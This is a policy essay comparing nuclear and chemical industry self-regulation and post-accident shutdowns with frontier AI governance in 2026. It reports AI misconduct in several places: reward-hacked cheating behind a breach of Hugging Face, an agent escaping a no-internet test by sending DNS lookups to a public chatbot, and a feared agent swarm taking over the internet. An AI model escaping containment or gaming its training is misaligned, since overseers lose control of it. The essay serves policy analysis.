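INPO probably improved safety, since it addressed training and management, which both inquiries after Three Mile Island had identified as the main weaknesses. But the evidence supports INPO and the NRC working together, and there is little evidence of what INPO could have done alone. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling in 2010, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted one only in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

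### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal leaked poisonous gas that killed thousands of people. American chemical companies already had a bad reputation, and their trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s. Nash observes that such codes tend to appear in industries that the public thinks unsafe or untrustworthy.

Every member of the association had to take part. According to Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, managers had to assess the risks of accidents, write an emergency plan, train workers and tell the community. The programme did not require any particular technology or level of performance. In its early years members assessed their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for failing to make any.

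Many chemical companies had stayed outside the programme, so King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), could compare members with non-members, which nobody can do for INPO. They used the federal Toxics Release Inventory, in which plants report the chemicals they release each year. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that their data covered 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996.

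King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated the emissions expected from a plant of a given size and industry. The gap between expected and actual emissions showed how clean each plant was for its type. They then combined the results for each company's plants and compared how members and non-members changed over time.

Members did not improve faster than non-members after the programme began, and some results suggest that they improved more slowly. They had tended to be dirtier than their competitors at the start, which should have left them more easy improvements to make. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little, a problem that Lenox (2004) discusses in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* in terms of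 adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding.

The study may understate the programme's benefit, since non-members could have copied its good practices. Emissions are also a poor measure of a programme meant partly to prevent accidents, and later research found fewer accidents at members' plants, though not less pollution. The association seems to have accepted part of the criticism. In the 2000s it began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems.

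### When self-policing works

A simple calculation shows why the two programmes differed. Suppose a company can save *s* a year by dropping a safeguard, which raises the yearly chance of an accident by *p*. An accident would cost the company *L*. Inspectors would notice the missing safeguard with probability *d*, and the industry would then impose a penalty *F*. A company that cares only about money keeps the safeguard if

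*p* × *L* + *d* × *F* > *s*

Suppose a safeguard costs a company $50 million a year and reduces the chance of an accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost the company $2 billion and its competitors another $8 billion in lost business and new restrictions. The safeguard therefore prevents $100 million of expected losses across the industry, which is more than it costs. But only $20 million of those losses would fall on the company itself, so it does better to drop the safeguard.

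If inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing, a penalty above $60 million changes the decision, but if the chance is only 10%, the penalty has to exceed $300 million. Without inspections or penalties, a company would keep the safeguard only out of goodwill.

Someone has to pay for the inspections. The company's competitors would together save $80 million in expected losses, which is $16 million each if there are five competitors and about $530,000 each if there are 150. A small group is therefore much more likely to organise and pay for inspections. Finally, a company facing a penalty can leave a voluntary scheme unless leaving would expose it to something worse, usually a regulator.

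| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Chemical companies in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies | Every reactor owner joined | Well over 100 members, and many companies outside |
| Shared reputation | An accident at one plant could close the others | Public distrust affected all, but few people knew most firms by name |
| Inspection | Outside teams at every plant | Members assessed themselves |
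| Sanctions | Grades, premiums and pressure on executives | Expulsion, which the association did not use |
| Credible regulator | The NRC could shut a plant | Officials enforced pollution law but not the code |

AI developers clearly meet the first condition now if one counts only American companies. The six companies that signed the White House accord include the leading American developers. But Chinese developers compete for the same users and belong to no such group. Newcomers may also refuse to join, as nuclear start-ups are doing now. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026.

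AI companies only partly share a reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it. Yet AI companies might gain a good deal from a rival's incident, since a customer alarmed by OpenAI's agents can move to Anthropic. In 1979 most utilities sold electricity in separate territories and could not take one another's customers, so they had nothing to gain from a neighbour's accident.

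### OpenAI's two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI's conduct after July 2026 is the best evidence so far of what an AI company will do without an order. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. This method trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and OpenAI had found that it had rewarded some of the cheating behind the breach. The company's largest planned run remained on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI had a second reason to slow down, since tests suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

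OpenAI improved its monitoring during the pause and estimates that the new system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A competitor could therefore save about $20 million for every $100 million of computing it left unmonitored. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Its revenue in the second quarter was $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion.

On 20 September, an agent on an information-search test escaped again. It was supposed to have no internet access, but it could reach a service that looks up websites' network addresses, and it used those lookups to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for a second time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the company would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own system to look for others.

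On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

These were real sacrifices, and OpenAI made them faster than any agency could have. The NRC's staff took nearly two months just to describe their freeze to the commissioners. OpenAI also stopped training, which a ban on releases would not have covered. It deserves credit for disclosing the September escape, which was much less serious than the July breach.

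Still, OpenAI alone decided that its first repairs were good enough, and it was proved wrong within about five weeks of announcing them. It had set restart criteria, but nobody outside the company could check whether it had met them. Some people wondered whether a company might one day use safety as an excuse for a training run that had simply gone badly. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so, but outsiders would have trouble telling. No other company had to stop, although Amodei acknowledged similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

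### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside inspectors could settle some of these doubts. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access much like an employee's. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require them to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

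METR's first results from this work appeared on 5 November. One report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the report, and that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had a respectable reason, which was to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, but the public must still take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

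Anthropic had assessed the risk that AI would speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed it. A company checking its own work is tempted to decide such a question in its favour.

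OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays, as it explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some of METR's staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

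The complaint about social ties would also apply to INPO, since utilities pay for it, lend it staff and oversee it. But they also gave it what the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls "ample authority" to press members for change, and ties matter less when a bad report has consequences. METR's lack of authority is the more serious complaint. It can embarrass Anthropic, but it cannot raise an insurance premium, and no regulator is waiting for its grade. Staffing is also a problem. INPO has almost four people for every American reactor, although its staff also work with plants abroad.

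In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they regard as the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as the next goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. The paper also recommends banning companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies, and creating a body to accredit auditors and remove bad ones.

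That last proposal would provide part of the missing sanction. A regulator could go further by making an auditor's report a condition of approval. The regulator should also receive the unredacted version, since officials can protect trade secrets that a public report must leave out.

### Agreeing to slow down

A developer that slows down alone may lose business to one that does not, so some executives now want companies to slow down together. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm more capable than the one in July might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.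 He used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make models safe and outsiders time to confirm it, without halting training.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition made AI more dangerous but asked why the industry should regulate itself. Karpf argued that Anthropic's chief executive was a poor choice of referee because the company was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead does stand to gain from a slowdown. Although this doesn't make the proposal wrong, it is a reason for somebody else to set the limit.

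On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and move them only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that their suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model might give it one in four, for a perplexity of 4. In general,

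perplexity = e^(−average of ln *q*)

where *q* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. The measure is cheap, needs no expert graders, and changes smoothly as models improve.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using perplexity as the measure would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

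That last objection seems decisive for an agreement meant to prevent another incident like July's. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning because the trouble had arisen there, and a limit on perplexity would have encouraged more reinforcement learning. Perplexity could still serve as a first screen, much as training compute does in capability rules, if the agreement also required direct tests of dangerous abilities and gave evaluators access to training runs.

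American antitrust law is a further obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to produce less, even, perhaps, when their motive is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Six developers that agreed to delay their next models would risk the same ruling. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

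Several arrangements carry less antitrust risk. Each company can pause on its own, as OpenAI did. Companies can exchange information about security flaws and write common safety standards, which is most of what INPO does, provided they don't discuss prices or release dates. They can jointly ask Congress for a law. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and the Defense Production Act offers a defence against antitrust claims for some government-sponsored voluntary agreements. The simplest solution is for a regulator to order the pause, because companies that obey an order have not made an agreement.

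### Insurers as inspectors

Insurance could provide the penalty that voluntary schemes lack, and it would not have to wait for a new regulator. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has reason to inspect the company, charge it more if its safety is poor, and refuse to cover the worst risks.

Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion loss for which it would be liable. Full cover would cost at least $100 million a year. If inspectors confirm safeguards that halve the chance, the premium can fall by $50 million, so the developer saves money by adopting any such safeguards that cost less than that a year. But if the policy covers only the first $1 billion, the saving falls to $5 million. Insurance with a low limit therefore does little to encourage safeguards against large losses.

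Insurance can also make companies careless, because the insurer will pay for the harm they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. Insurers sometimes enforce safety codes, pay for research and lobby for stricter rules. In other cases they have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information. Trout expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that harm third parties, because customers punish a company more reliably for a bad product than for harming other people.

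Trout's solution resembles the nuclear mutual. A law would require the leading developers to insure against catastrophe, and would encourage them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. A company could not meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns. If six members shared a $10 billion loss equally, each would pay about $1.7 billion, so every member would want the other five inspected. With only one insurer, no rival could win business by charging less and accepting lax standards. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which may profit from such a law, although the company did not fund the research.

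An insurer would have trouble setting a premium because, as with backfits, reasonable estimates of the chance of another incident can differ tenfold, and the fair premium would differ with them. The insurer could still make inspection a condition of cover, which requires no exact figure. Liability is a harder problem. A company only insures against losses it expects to bear, and American courts have not settled who pays when an AI agent harms a stranger. No insurer can cover the worst cases either. Congress would have to clarify liability before insurers could perform many of a regulator's functions, and even then they would have no power to stop a model.

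### Whether voluntary action delays the law

Critics fear that voluntary measures persuade legislators that no law is needed. President Trump has already praised the companies' "self-policing" while opposing federal legislation. Companies may also act just when public attention makes a law possible, then do less once attention moves on. The voluntary programme that legislators accept in place of a law may itself be weak. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) identified collective-action problems and other weaknesses in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, and argued for a more effective approach to regulating the industry.

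One argument for leaving the response to the companies is that they work out in practice what a law can later require. California and New York made developers publish safety policies after several had begun doing so voluntarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI's use to improve itself, and a controlled pace of development. It presented Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards such a law. However, Anthropic's draft bill would make it hard for officials to stop a model, so a company's practices may be more useful to legislators than the bills it drafts.

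Voluntary standards can also carry legal weight before any legislature acts. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, which can be stricter than common practice. In a 1932 case, tugboats lost their cargo in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Most tugs carried no working radio, but the court held the owner liable because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. A developer could lose a lawsuit for the same reason if it skips monitoring that its competitors have shown to be affordable.

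The history of nuclear training supports both sides, because voluntary action delayed a binding rule by about eight years but also supplied most of its content. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue rules or guidance on the training of plant staff. INPO was already building a system to accredit training programmes, and in 1985 the NRC endorsed it instead of writing regulations. A consumer group sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had required binding rules. The NRC issued one in 1993, based on the approach that INPO's programmes already used.

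A legislature can get the second result without the first by setting a date. The accord's signatories have already promised external auditors and minimum standards. Congress could provide that any of these standards an independent reviewer finds adequate will bind every frontier developer a year later, and that the regulator will write its own standards where the companies have produced none.

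## When the response costs more than it saves

A government that doesn't trust an industry to fix its own problems can shut it down, and the shutdown can do more harm than it prevents. After the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, American owners kept their reactors running while they carried out the NRC's orders. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within days, and within 14 months Japan had none running. Economists have since estimated how many deaths the two shutdowns caused and how much money they cost.

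### How Japan's reactors stopped

Japan had 54 reactors, which supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. On the day of the 2011 earthquake, about a third were already off for inspection or repairs, and ten more shut down immediately, according to Duffield's *Japanese Energy Policy after Fukushima Daiichi* (2015). Roughly two dozen kept running.

Each reactor had to stop for a routine inspection after 13 months of operation. The government now refused to let any reactor restart without the support of local leaders, many of whom were opposed. It asked one power company to shut two reactors that seemed vulnerable to earthquakes, but it did not order the remaining plants to close. Their reactors stopped one after another as inspections came due, and stayed off. World Nuclear News' *Japanese reactors await restart approvals* reported that at one point only five were running, while 32 had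 stopped for inspection and had no permission to restart. The last running reactor stopped on 5 May 2012.

Nishikawa (2012) wrote in the Asahi Shimbun article *Official wavering made nuclear-free dreams a reality* that no concerted policy lay behind this result. The government kept changing its conditions for restarting reactors. In June 2011 the industry minister declared the plants safe and asked a governor to approve a restart. After other local officials objected, the government introduced stress tests, which calculated each plant's safety margin. Power companies submitted results for 19 reactors, but the governor of Fukui did not consider the tests sufficient and asked for provisional safety standards. Four ministers began writing them on 3 April 2012 and declared two reactors at the Ohi plant safe ten days later. Another reactor was waiting for a safety commission whose officials didn't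 know how long it would exist.

Local leaders in Japan could prevent a reactor from restarting but could not order a running one to shut down. The national government had made local consent a condition for a reactor's first restart under the later safety standards, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body. But when a new governor of Kagoshima asked a power company to suspend two running reactors, the company refused, and NS Energy reported that he had no legal power to insist. Because a reactor shut down for inspection needed several people's agreement to restart, the inspection calendar had more effect on which reactors were running than any minister's decision.

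### The new regulator and the slow restarts

Japan's old nuclear regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In September 2012 the country replaced it with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which issued new standards in July 2013. The standards required stronger tsunami defences, alternative power supplies, filtered vents and backup control rooms. Meeting them cost $700 million to $1 billion per reactor.

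Four companies quickly applied to restart 12 reactors. The NRA's chairman expected each review to take about six months, but the first approval, for two reactors at Sendai, took 14 months. Those reactors restarted in August and October 2015. Duffield attributes the delay partly to the NRA's wish to gain public trust and partly to a shortage of experts, who could evaluate only a few sites at a time. Courts caused further delays: one blocked two reactors at Takahama for most of 2015, and another ordered them to shut down soon after they restarted in early 2016, according to DW.

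By 2026, only 15 reactors had restarted and 10 more were still seeking approval, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. Two reactors at Tomari have been under review since July 2013.

Some of the caution was justified. In July 2024 the NRA concluded that a reactor at Tsuruga did not meet its standards because an active fault ran underneath it. A quick restart of the whole fleet might have put that reactor back in service. But the NRA could have examined the most doubtful sites first and let others run under provisional rules, as the two Ohi reactors did for about 14 months from July 2012.

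### Deaths from higher electricity prices

Japan replaced most of the lost nuclear power with imported fossil fuels. The blackouts officials had feared did not happen, but electricity bills rose steeply, according to DW's *Brief nuclear shutdown in Japan*. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examined whether the higher bills had killed people.

Regions had depended on nuclear power to different degrees, so their electricity prices rose by different amounts, in some places by more than a third. The economists used these differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use as prices rose, and how many more died in very cold weather. They studied 21 large cities with about 28% of Japan's population and attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. If the rest of the country responded similarly, the total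 was about 4,600. They cited an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima, and at that time nobody had attributed a death directly to radiation. They concluded that the halt had "contributed to more deaths than the accident itself".

That comparison doesn't show whether the halt was a mistake, because stopping the other reactors could not undo the accident. The deaths from higher prices need to be compared with the deaths the halt could still prevent, and that number depends on the chance of another accident.

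The number of deaths caused by the higher prices is also uncertain. World fuel prices were high and the yen fell sharply from late 2012, so bills would have risen somewhat anyway. The government was also urging people to save electricity. In *Energy Saving May Kill*, the economists Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that these campaigns increased deaths, especially on very hot days, and that incentives other than price explained most of the fall in electricity use. If they are right, the shortage still killed people, but the government could have saved many of them cheaply by telling older people to keep using their air conditioners.

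### Germany's three-month moratorium

Germany passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power by about 2022. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years in late 2010, but reversed itself within days of the Fukushima accident. It announced a three-month moratorium during which the seven oldest reactors would be off while experts reviewed safety. An eighth, Krümmel, was already off because of technical problems.

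The state of Hesse ordered RWE, a power company, to shut its two reactors at Biblis. The state relied on a section of the Atomic Energy Act that allows a temporary shutdown if a plant breaks its licence terms or if radiation may endanger people or property. RWE complied but challenged the orders in court. In February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled them unlawful, because the state had not given RWE a hearing and had not shown that the legal conditions were met. That December, a federal court rejected the state's attempt to appeal. RWE sued for €235 million in damages. Another company, E.ON, had also shut its reactors and later claimed about €380 million. A court in Hanover rejected the claim because E.ON had not challenged the orders at the time.

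The rulings came much too late to affect the reactors. In May 2011 Germany's Reactor Safety Commission reported that the country's plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. A separate ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, and that summer parliament voted to make the temporary closure of the eight reactors permanent and to close the other nine by the end of 2022. The safety review had not found a fault that required the eight to stay closed. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the gas crisis. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion to settle disputes over the phase-out law.

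Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the wider costs in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-out*. They used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to work out how the electricity system would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The 2019 version of the study put the cost at about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that came from around 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, which implies a value of at least $7.6 million per death. The 2022 version lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

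Such figures depend strongly on the choice of comparison. The 2011 decision closed eight reactors earlier than the 2002 law required and left the final date roughly unchanged, but it removed many more years of output when compared with the 2010 extensions. The study also treats wind and solar output as the same with or without the phase-out, though supporters can reply that the phase-out encouraged investment in both. European law caps total carbon emissions from power stations, so some of the additional German emissions may have displaced emissions elsewhere, but this would not reduce the harm to people breathing the smoke locally.

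### How dangerous the reactors would have to be

Both studies measure the shutdowns' harms better than their benefits, which include a lower risk of accidents and less radioactive waste. Waste remains a problem in Japan. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) links a restart there to weaknesses in the country's plans for storing it. The break-even method for stop orders can show how large the accident risk would have to be to justify a shutdown. If a shutdown costs *C* a year, affects *N* reactors and prevents accidents that would each cost *L*, it pays for itself when each reactor would otherwise have an accident at least once every *N* × *L* ÷ *C* years of operation.

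In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at ¥21.5 trillion, or very roughly €200 billion. The same year, a Japanese energy institute estimated that idling one gigawatt of nuclear capacity for a year added ¥60 billion to fuel costs. At that rate, idling about 40 one-gigawatt reactors would add ¥2.4 trillion a year.

| Shutdown | Yearly cost | Cost of an accident | Reactors | Break-even accident rate |
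|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, fuel only | ¥2.4 trillion | ¥21.5 trillion | 40 | One in 360 reactor-years |
| Germany, low estimate | €3 billion | €200 billion | 8 | One in 530 reactor-years |
| Germany, high estimate | €8 billion | €200 billion | 8 | One in 200 reactor-years |

By 2011, the world's reactors had had about one major accident per 4,800 reactor-years, counting Fukushima as one accident. Japan's rate was higher, at about one per 1,500, but still only a quarter of the rate needed to justify the halt. An accident in Germany might have cost more than Fukushima because more people live near the plants and no ocean lies downwind. If it cost three times as much, the low estimate would break even at one accident per 1,600 reactor-years, which is still three times the worldwide rate.

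Both shutdowns therefore look like overreactions across whole groups of reactors, but shutting down a single plant could be justified. Keeping the Tsuruga reactor off costs about ¥66 billion a year in fuel, which is worthwhile if its yearly chance of a Fukushima-sized accident exceeds 0.3%. The chance might well be that high with an active fault underneath the reactor.

### A rule written for 14-ton engines

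Britain's Red Flag Acts imposed a smaller burden than the nuclear shutdowns, but it lasted a generation. In the 1860s, steam engines weighing up to 14 tons were starting to use country roads, where they frightened horses and had been involved in fatal accidents. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited them to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required a crew of three. Someone carrying a red flag had to walk at least 60 yards ahead. Horse-carriage and railway businesses, which stood to lose customers, lobbied for strict limits.

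By the 1890s, engineers were building cars that weighed about a ton, but the law still treated them as locomotives. An 1878 amendment had removed the requirement to carry a flag but still required someone to walk ahead of each vehicle. Parliament repealed these rules for light vehicles in 1896 and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

Critics have long blamed the acts for Britain's slow start in making cars. The rules can't explain all of it, since there were few cars to hold back during their first two decades, and Karl Benz patented his petrol car in Germany only in 1886. But Parliament tied the restrictions to a category of machine and set no date for reviewing whether that category still made sense. A training-compute threshold for AI models could go out of date in the same way, and much sooner.

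### Why stops grow and last

Vivid harms attract more attention than statistical ones. Television showed the explosions at Fukushima around the world, but nobody could identify the people who died because of electricity bills. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein explained how such attention can reinforce itself. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall examples. Those who know little about it treat other people's alarm as evidence, and some who have doubts keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Each statement of concern makes the danger easier to recall, so more people become alarmed. Activists, companies and officials can start the process deliberately.

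The theory explains how alarm spreads, but it doesn't show that the alarm is mistaken. Japanese voters had good reasons for distrust. Investigations found that lax oversight had contributed to the accident, and in July 2011 it emerged that a ministry and a power company had rigged a public forum on nuclear safety. Availability bias can also make people complacent before a first accident, when they have no example to recall. Trout lists it among the likely weaknesses of a young AI industry.

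Officials' incentives also favor keeping reactors shut. A governor who approves a restart will be blamed if the reactor melts down, but if the governor refuses and somebody dies in a cold flat, nobody will trace the death to that decision. The problem gets worse when several officials must agree. The U.S. Energy Information Administration lists the regulator, the central government and local governments among those whose approval a Japanese restart needed. If four officials each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all four would agree only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

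Temporary measures also tend to have nobody responsible for ending them. In 2012 Japan had ministers for energy and safety, a regulator awaiting abolition and governors who could in effect veto reactor restarts, but nobody had the job of ending the shutdown by a particular date. When a regulator orders a stop, it could give that job to one senior official, separate from the investigators, who would report every two weeks on the stop's costs and on what still prevents it from ending.

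### Signs of overreaction

A regulator can't wait ten years for economists to publish a cost study, but three signs would have been visible within months in Japan, Germany or both.

One warning sign is that the criteria for restarting keep changing. Between June 2011 and July 2013, the Japanese government's basis for letting nuclear reactors restart went from a minister's assurance to stress tests, then provisional standards, then a new set of rules. A power company that met one condition could not count on being allowed to restart its reactors. New evidence can justify a change, so the concern is a new condition that follows a political objection without any new finding about the danger.

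Another warning sign is a response much broader than the cause of the accident. A tsunami disabled Fukushima's cooling, but Germany chose which reactors to shut down by their age, and no comparable tsunami threatened them. The first deepwater drilling moratorium had a similar weakness. A broad stop may be sensible in the first week after an accident, because nobody knows the cause yet. It becomes suspicious if officials don't narrow the order after investigators identify the cause.

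The third sign is that nobody has estimated what users will turn to instead. Japanese officials planned for shortages and set a target of cutting summer demand by 15% around Tokyo, but they gave much less attention to what people would do without heating and cooling. An AI regulator should ask what users will do without a withdrawn model. Suppose a share *s* of them switch to a substitute that is *r* times as dangerous per user. Withdrawing the model increases the total danger if *s* × *r* is greater than 1. If 40% of users move to an open-weight model with no safeguards and three times the risk per user, the danger rises by 20%.

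None of these signs proves that a response is doing more harm than good. The NRC's 1979 pause began without restart criteria, but it was still defensible because the agency knew so little about the accident. Two or three signs together, several months after the incident, should prompt a formal review.

### What an over-long AI pause would cost

Suppose again that pausing all American developers' releases costs them and their users $200 million a day. A three-month pause would cost about $18 billion. In the nuclear pause of 1979, it took five times as long as the regulator's staff had expected before a plant could run at full power, and a similar overrun would raise the cost to $90 billion. The daily cost might also grow as developers made more improvements that customers could not use. Many of the losses would be hard to see, such as the damage from a software flaw that a better model would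 have found in time.

Some companies would gain from an AI pause. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* reports that higher electricity prices raised most producers' profits at customers' expense. A pause would likewise help whoever sells the alternatives. Foreign developers could win customers, and so could American companies whose current models were ahead, because no rival could release a better one. Large developers could keep using unreleased models for their own work, while a start-up with one product and a year's cash might fail. A regulator should therefore be wary of a company that lobbies for a longer pause, as Parliament should have been wary of the railways' lobbying in 1865.

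### When a stop that looks excessive is still right

Some harms, unlike a power cut, are permanent. Economists have argued since the 1970s that a decision-maker who expects to learn more soon should give up some immediate benefit to avoid an irreversible step. On this view, people who call a pause wasteful because no disaster followed are judging it with knowledge the regulator did not have.

Suppose an incident suggests a 1% chance that several models share a fault that could lead to a permanent loss of control, and that society values avoiding this at $10 trillion. If the fault exists, a three-month pause gives investigators a 50% chance of finding and repairing it. The expected benefit of the pause is 1% × 50% × $10 trillion, or $50 billion, and its cost is $18 billion. The pause is therefore worthwhile, even though there is a 99% chance that no such fault exists and the pause will look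 like an overreaction.

The same calculation limits how long the pause should last. If investigators have found nothing after three months and have only a 10% chance of finding the fault in the next three, an extension is worth $10 billion at most and costs another $18 billion, because a pause that ends without a repair only postpones the danger. The case for a pause is also weak where stopping can't prevent the harm.

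Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) raised a broader objection, that a rule against taking any serious risk would forbid both action and inaction, since each can kill people. The deaths that Neidell and colleagues attributed to higher electricity prices were as irreversible as deaths from radiation. The reply has to rest on scale, because Japan recovered from expensive electricity, but people might not recover from losing control of a model that can copy itself. A regulator that relies on irreversibility should therefore explain why the harm would be permanent and how the stop would prevent it.

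Shutdowns can become irreversible too. RWE began dismantling the Biblis nuclear plant in 2017, so a later German government could not have reopened it cheaply. An AI regulator can avoid this by requiring developers to keep a withdrawn model's parameters and test records in secure storage, which costs far less than keeping a reactor ready to run.

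## When an incident changes nothing

Germany and Japan closed reactors that had done no harm, but governments often pass no new law after a serious accident. By early December 2026, more than four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Congress had passed no statute on frontier AI. Accidents in other fields show which conditions are usually needed before a law follows, and how long it takes.

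### From accident to statute

The political scientist John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews about American health and transport policy. He concluded that major change needs three things at once: a problem officials cannot ignore, a workable proposal, and politicians who want to act. He called such a moment a policy window. An accident can create the problem in a day, but a proposal may take years to work out, and the window has usually closed by then.

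The 1962 law that made manufacturers prove their drugs worked is a good example. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, and by the summer of 1962 his bill had lost most of its force. Then the thalidomide story broke in the American press, and Congress passed a stronger bill within three months. Although the problem with thalidomide was its safety, Congress adopted a test of effectiveness because Kefauver had one ready.

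Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied "focusing events", the sudden, visible harms that move an issue up the political agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), he used congressional testimony and news coverage to compare earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes led to debate about prevention because seismologists and engineers had organised to argue for it, while hurricanes led mainly to debate about relief because no comparable group was pressing for stronger buildings. His *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) found that officials may not act on what they learn. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, a White House commission recommended tighter aviation security, but much of that work had still not been done by September 2001.

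A larger disaster does not necessarily lead to a larger change in the law. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled less than a tenth as much oil as the Deepwater Horizon well did in 2010. Congress had been arguing about oil-spill liability for well over a decade, and 17 months after the tanker ran aground it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which phased out single-hulled tankers. Congress left drilling law almost unchanged after the 2010 spill.

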